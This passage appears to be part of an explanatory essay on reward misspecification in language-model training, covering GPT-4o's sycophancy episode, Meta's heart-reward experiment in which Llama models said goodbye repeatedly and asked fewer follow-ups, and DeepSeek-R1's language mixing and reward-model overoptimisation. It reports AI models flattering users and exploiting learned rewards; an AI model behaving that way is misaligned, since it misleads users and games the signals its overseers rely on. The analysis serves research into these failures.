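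The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. An earlier notice, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

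A change of weights can do this without any reward becoming less accurate. Suppose the primary reward takes one point off a flattering answer and the user-feedback reward adds 1.5. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, flattery costs half a point overall. With equal weights, it earns a quarter of a point. At $\beta=0.5$, training would cut the odds of flattery to 37% of their starting value in the first case and raise them by 65% in the second. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI published none.)

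Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. A few expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

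Those users' reactions are the strongest evidence for misspecification. If people approved of the new responses, collecting more of their feedback on such responses would not have corrected the reward. Audits of reward models have also found a preference for flattery, as described earlier. But OpenAI changed several things at once and released no reward scores, so we can't tell from its account how much the new reward contributed, or whether any reward model was extrapolating.

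Meta ran a controlled experiment on much the same kind of reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a response with a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and different weights on the predicted hearts. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

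| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the reward model's training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. People tend to leave one as a conversation ends. The reward model learned this correlation, so optimizing against it taught the policy to end conversations.

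This is better evidence for misspecification than either OpenAI case, because the pattern that the policy exploited was already in the reward model's training data. Optimising that model's score also brought more hearts from real users, as it should if its predictions held up on the new text. But hearts were an incomplete measure of a good response, and the score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

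The goodbyes explain little of the gain. If each earned twice the average number of hearts, the extra goodbyes would account for about 2 of the 28 points. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone the team saw in the responses. The reward model's preference for "bye" was within its training distribution, although replying "bye" to several messages of gibberish in a row may well not have been. Policy training already included a KL penalty, and the team limited the goodbyes by restricting the weight on hearts.

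### Incoherent and mixed-language text

No laboratory appears to have publicly traced incoherent or mixed-language text in a released product to a learned reward. In the best-known case of language mixing, the reward came from automatic checks. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded it only for correct answers in the required format. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning, which they attribute to its base model's mostly Chinese and English training text.

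This language mixing did not come from overoptimising a reward model, since training used none. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models usually give their final answers in the user's language and mix languages mainly in their reasoning, which rewards for correct answers leave unconstrained. When Guo and colleagues added a reward for keeping to one language in a smaller model, its language stayed consistent but its coding score fell slightly, so mixing may help a little.

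In one stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, a helpfulness reward model scored its responses to general questions. The reward model was fitted to 66,000 pairs of responses that another language model had compared. In one run, this reward kept rising while results on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, got worse. Guo and colleagues attribute this to systematic biases or inaccuracies in the reward model, and they used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. They don't describe the resulting text as broken, but they saw incoherent text at that stage when they sampled at higher temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more probable. They therefore lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7.

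*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a closer match, from research on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Models trained directly on their own judgements of their stories began to insert non-English tokens into the stories. In the published example, a string of stray symbols interrupts an otherwise fluent English sentence. A measure of repeated phrases also rose, from 11.5 before training to 13.6 after. The inserted tokens look like text that the starting model would rarely produce and that the judge overrated. But the judge was the model itself, so it is again unclear what would count as familiar.

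### Runs that users never see

Developers stop or discard training runs that produce nonsense, so its absence from products is weak evidence about how often training produces it. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up as a collapsing evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. A policy that writes nonsense would usually cause one of those changes.

Researchers sometimes report the models and data they exclude. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of training that rewards misbehaviour, excluded one run's final model from every evaluation. That model's reasoning was missing on most turns, and it gave usable answers to only 11% of the questions in one test. Guo and colleagues filtered mixed-language reasoning out of the data for DeepSeek-R1's next round of fine-tuning, which kept this fault, unlike the goblins, from passing to the next model.

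Checks before release can greatly change which faults users see. Suppose 20 training runs produce broken text and another 20 produce a fluent but irritating habit. If the checks catch 95% of the broken models and 20% of those with the habit, 1 broken model and 16 with the habit reach users. The best examples of broken text, such as the gymnastics summaries, come from researchers who deliberately overtrained a policy and published the results.
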